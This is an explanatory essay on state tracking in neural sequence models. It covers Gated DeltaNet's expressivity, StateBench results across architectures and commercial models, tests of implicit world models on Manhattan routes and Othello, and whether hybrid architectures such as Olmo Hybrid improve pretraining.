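Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent layer whose memory is a matrix S. Each input supplies a key k of length 1, a value v and a write strength β. Leaving out a factor that lets old contents fade, the update is

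S_t = (I − β k kᵀ) S_{t−1} + β k vᵀ.

With β = 1, the layer replaces whatever it had stored under the key k with v, and with β = 0 it leaves the memory unchanged, so one layer is enough for a flip-flop. The update is linear in S, as in Mamba, so the model can process long stretches of input in parallel during training. But Mamba can only rescale each coordinate of its state separately, while Gated DeltaNet can mix coordinates.

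Gated DeltaNet can express every finite automaton if negative eigenvalues are allowed. The matrix I − β k kᵀ, with k a unit vector, has eigenvalues 1 and 1 − β, so it has a negative eigenvalue when β is above 1. For example, if k = (1, −1)/√2, the matrix replaces each of two stored items with their average when β = 1 and swaps them when β = 2.

The training sequences had between 8 and 256 updates, and the longest test sequences had 64,000, or 250 times as many.

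| Network | r-trivial and aperiodic | Solvable | General finite |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformer, no position encoding | learned, but fails just beyond 256 | doesn't generalise | not fully learned |
| transformer, rotary encoding | learned, holds to about ten times 256 | doesn't generalise | not fully learned |
| Gated DeltaNet, no negative eigenvalues | generalises | generalises | learned, but fails just beyond 256 |
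| Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues | generalises | generalises | learned, holds to about ten times 256 |

The hybrids behaved much like the Gated DeltaNet layers they contained.

The success of Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues on solvable tasks was a surprise. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues had proved in 2025 that such layers can't compute parity. Their proof assumes exact arithmetic, however, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives an example in which rounding gets around it. Let k = (−0.8, 0.6) and β = 1, start from the memory (0.12, 0.15), and round every product to two decimal places. The next input gives

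0.36 × 0.12 + 0.48 × 0.15 ≈ 0.04 + 0.07 = 0.11

0.48 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.15 ≈ 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16.

The next input takes (0.11, 0.16) back to (0.12, 0.15), so the memory alternates between two values and records whether the number of inputs is odd or even. Without rounding, the memory would change at the first input and then stay the same. The example proves that these layers can count modulo 2, but nobody has shown that the trained networks count this way.

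### An unexpected failure at the easiest level

The transformers' failures on aperiodic sequences agree with the theory of length generalisation, since the flip-flop has no C-RASP program. Their failures on solvable sequences are compatible with the theorem that transformers with averaging hard attention can handle every solvable automaton, because that theorem doesn't cover training.

The r-trivial results are much harder to reconcile with theory. Transformers can express r-trivial automata even at fixed precision, every such automaton has a C-RASP program, and the small networks that Yang and colleagues trained did generalise on this class. In the r-trivial version of StateBench, longer sequences also contain more lines with the right answer, so the usual explanation for failures on long inputs, that a few decisive symbols lose influence as the rest of the input grows, doesn't fit. A head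 that averaged over all the lines assigning to a variable would receive as strong a signal at 64,000 updates as at 256.

The cause probably lies in the solutions training finds, since C-RASP's guarantee covers only an idealised learner. The two experiments also differed greatly. Yang and colleagues used small alphabets, gave feedback at every step and picked the best of many networks, whereas StateBench requires a network to connect up to 16 names with many possible values, and to learn this by predicting text. The r-trivial class describes how the state changes, but not how hard it is to match names to values.

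A smaller puzzle is that transformers with rotary encodings also worked on aperiodic sequences of up to about 2,500 updates. They could still fail on longer sequences, but few practical tasks involve so many updates.

### From pretrained to frontier models

The pretrained models were not trained on StateBench. The largest were Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, and Olmo Hybrid, a closely matched model in which Gated DeltaNet replaces three quarters of the attention layers. Smaller models trained on the same kind of text included a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet model and hybrids. Most of the training used sequences of at most 8,000 tokens, and a final stage raised this limit to 64,000.

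All the models did well on r-trivial problems except the transformer with 275 million parameters, whose accuracy fell to chance on inputs longer than 8,000 tokens. On aperiodic problems, the two largest models reached only about 90% accuracy, and every model got worse as inputs grew, even within the first 8,000 tokens. On general finite problems, all the models performed at chance at every length.

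These scores are favourable because the researchers report each model's best result over the six formats, and the format made a large difference. The small models were nearly perfect on r-trivial problems written as magic numbers, but close to chance on the same sequences written as spreadsheet instructions.

Olmo Hybrid is an especially clear example of a model failing at a task its architecture can express. Its Gated DeltaNet layers have negative eigenvalues, so they can express every finite automaton, and smaller networks of the same design learned the general finite level when trained on it. Pretraining on text apparently provides too little relevant training, or the wrong kind, for the model to do the task from a prompt.

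The commercial models were Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna. They had to write the final state themselves, so guessing would almost never succeed. All four did well on r-trivial and aperiodic problems. On solvable and general finite problems, their accuracy fell as inputs got longer and was close to zero somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

How to interpret these results depends heavily on how much reasoning text the models could write before answering and whether they had tools. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* doesn't state either. A model with a Python interpreter could solve the code-format problems by running them. Even without one, a model that wrote out each change would need only a small lookup at every step.

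Such a trace would be long. The benchmark's longest prompts have about 15 tokens per update, which would mean that failures begin at roughly 700 to 4,000 updates. A model might run out of space, skip steps to save text, or make a mistake. Mistakes alone could produce the observed difference between levels, because a wrong value disappears only when a constant overwrites it. Every update assigns a constant at the aperiodic level, but at most 64 updates do at the two harder levels.

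The results are therefore good evidence that these models are unreliable on long state-tracking tasks when prompted in this way. Because the TC0 limit covers only a single forward pass, the results are poor evidence about it.

### How often real code needs the harder levels

Failures at the two harder levels might matter little if ordinary programs mostly overwrite variables. To find out, the researchers measured each sequence's sensitivity, which they define as the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final output. The median sensitivity was 0.08 for r-trivial and aperiodic problems, 0.76 for solvable ones and 0.75 for general finite ones.

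They then measured sensitivity the same way on CruxEval, a set of short Python functions with given inputs and outputs, after unrolling the loops. The distribution had two peaks, one at very low sensitivity and one at very high. They conclude that periodic state tracking, which aperiodic automata can't do, is important for understanding natural code.

The data don't fully support this conclusion. For word problems, sensitivity grows in proportion to input length exactly when the monoid isn't aperiodic, but this result concerns growing input lengths, not individual programs. A function that builds a string one character at a time is highly sensitive because every character appears in the output, yet it never counts modulo anything. StateBench itself contains r-trivial sequences with a sensitivity of 0.91. The CruxEval results do show that nearly every step matters in many real functions, which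 may make them hard for transformers whatever their class.

Within the general finite level, more sensitive problems were also harder, even for models that had learned the task. One would expect this from Hahn and Rofin's work on sensitive functions. Training on the problems in order of increasing sensitivity helped only the transformers with rotary encodings, and only slightly.

### Valid directions from an incoherent map

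StateBench gives a model the rules and has it report the final state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model trained only to continue sequences behaves as if it contained one consistent automaton.

The usual test checks whether the model's next symbol is legal, which can be very misleading. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns until each holds 1,000, a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. The model does not track the state at all, but this would show only after a long sequence of further moves.

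Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations, as the L* algorithm does to tell states apart. They have two tests. (The names also occur in the work on neurons in chain-of-thought transformers, where they mean something else.)

- Compression: take two sequences that lead to the same state. The model should allow the same continuations after both.
- Distinction: take two sequences that lead to different states. The continuations that the model allows after only one of them should match the ones that are legal after only one. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that are correct, and recall is the share of the true ones that the model finds.

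A model "allows" a continuation if it gives every symbol in it a probability above 1%.

They applied the tests to transformers trained on directions through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence named an origin and a destination from taxi data, followed by moves such as "north" or "east". A state is a pair of current intersection and destination, so there are about 21 million states. One training set used shortest paths, another used shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and a third used random walks. The transformers had 89 million or 1.5 billion parameters.

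| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest paths | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| altered shortest paths | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |

The first model found the true shortest path for 97% of new origin and destination pairs, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection from its vectors 91% of the time. But when 10% of its chosen turns were replaced with random legal ones, it reached the destination by a valid route only 8% of the time.

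Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from the routes that the random-walk model produced. Their method added a false street only when no true street could account for a move. The resulting map had streets pointing in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. As a control, they inserted errors into routes from the real map of Manhattan at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were not just isolated errors.

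Two features of the tests make the low scores weaker evidence against the models. The compression test gives each pair of sequences that lead to the same state either 0 or 1, because no continuation should be valid after one and invalid after the other. A pair scores 0 if a single probability is just above the 1% threshold after one sequence and just below it after the other. The distinction test is unfair to the models trained on shortest paths. Going around the block is legal, but such a model has good reason to give it almost no probability, and the test then counts a street as missing.

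Neither objection explains the models' failures with detours, although the detours did put them in situations unlike their training data. The model trained on random walks, which covered a much wider range of routes, did far better. The same pattern appeared with two models of the board game Othello that had performed similarly on the older tests. The one trained on randomly generated games did well on both tests and handled imposed moves almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games did badly on all of them.

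Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models from 2024 or earlier a puzzle about three people in three seats. A state is the set of seatings consistent with every statement so far. GPT-4 was right whenever the statements fixed the whole arrangement. But its compression score was only 0.21, because when two sets of statements left the same seatings possible, it often judged further statements differently. The eight models scored from 0.08 to 0.53. The automaton is r-trivial, because a new statement can only rule seatings out. So these models were inconsistent at the easiest of the four levels, with at most six seatings to consider, though much stronger models have since replaced them.

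### Does better state tracking improve pretraining?

If transformers are weak at state tracking, adding layers without this weakness might produce better language models. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues tested this by using about 6 trillion tokens to train the 7-billion-parameter hybrid described earlier.

The case for combining attention and recurrence in a hybrid model is that they have opposite weaknesses. A recurrent layer has a fixed-size memory, so it can't store an arbitrarily long list. A transformer can look up any entry in the list but is poor at tracking swaps. Merrill and colleagues studied a task that requires both abilities, in which a program swaps five variables many times and then uses one of them as an index into a list of bits. They proved that a hybrid can do this at every length and that a recurrent network can't. They also proved that a transformer can't if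 TC0 and NC1 differ.

Small trained models behaved accordingly. On the combined task, only the hybrid with negative eigenvalues stayed almost perfect at every length tested. The hybrid without them was 57% accurate at 128 swaps, little better than the 50% expected from guessing one bit. On swaps alone, the corresponding hybrid was 36% accurate at the same length, where guessing among five values would give 20%.

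Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer pretraining tokens. After both models were adapted to long texts by the same method, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9 on RULER at 64,000 tokens, and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. Extrapolating from smaller models, the researchers project that a transformer would need 1.3 times as much training text as a hybrid to reach the same loss at 1 billion parameters, and 1.9 times as much at 70 billion.

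Merrill and colleagues offer an explanation based on expressivity. They treat language modelling as a large collection of separate tasks, some common and some rare. An architecture that can't express a task has to approximate it with something like a large table, which takes more examples to learn. An architecture that can express more tasks would therefore reach a lower loss on the same amount of text. This argument holds within their simplified model of training, but it doesn't establish that state tracking made the difference.

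The researchers' own ablation suggests that the hybrids' advantage over transformers may not come from state tracking. They trained hybrids with and without negative eigenvalues and measured how well each predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). At 1 billion parameters, the hybrids scored 0.669 with negative eigenvalues and 0.667 without, while a transformer scored 0.682. Negative eigenvalues were decisive for tracking swaps in the researchers' tests, where the version without them failed, but they made no clear difference to language modelling. Swap tracking is therefore unlikely to be the source of the gain. Other kinds of state tracking could still contribute, because the version without negative eigenvalues can do more than its reputation suggests, as the rounding example shows. Gated DeltaNet may also help for other reasons, such as more stable training.

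After both models had learned to write long reasoning, Olmo Hybrid scored 5.6 points higher than the transformer on MMLU but 2.4 points lower on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. Merrill and colleagues suspect that training data and software developed for transformers put the hybrid at a disadvantage.

Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, introduced a layer that also stores a matrix but applies a non-linear function at every step, as older recurrent networks did. This allows richer updates, but training has to process each sequence one step at a time. They argue that older non-linear networks were poor language models mainly because their memories were too small. In models with 7 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for each token, their hybrid had a perplexity 0.4 to 0.5 points lower than a Gated DeltaNet hybrid whose recurrent memory was three times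 as large. Replacing only one recurrent layer with theirs gave similar gains in accuracy and slowed training by at most 6%.

Mishra and colleagues also report perfect state tracking on sequences longer than those in training. But they used the three-cup game, whose permutation group is solvable, so the result doesn't show whether the layer has an advantage on five cups.
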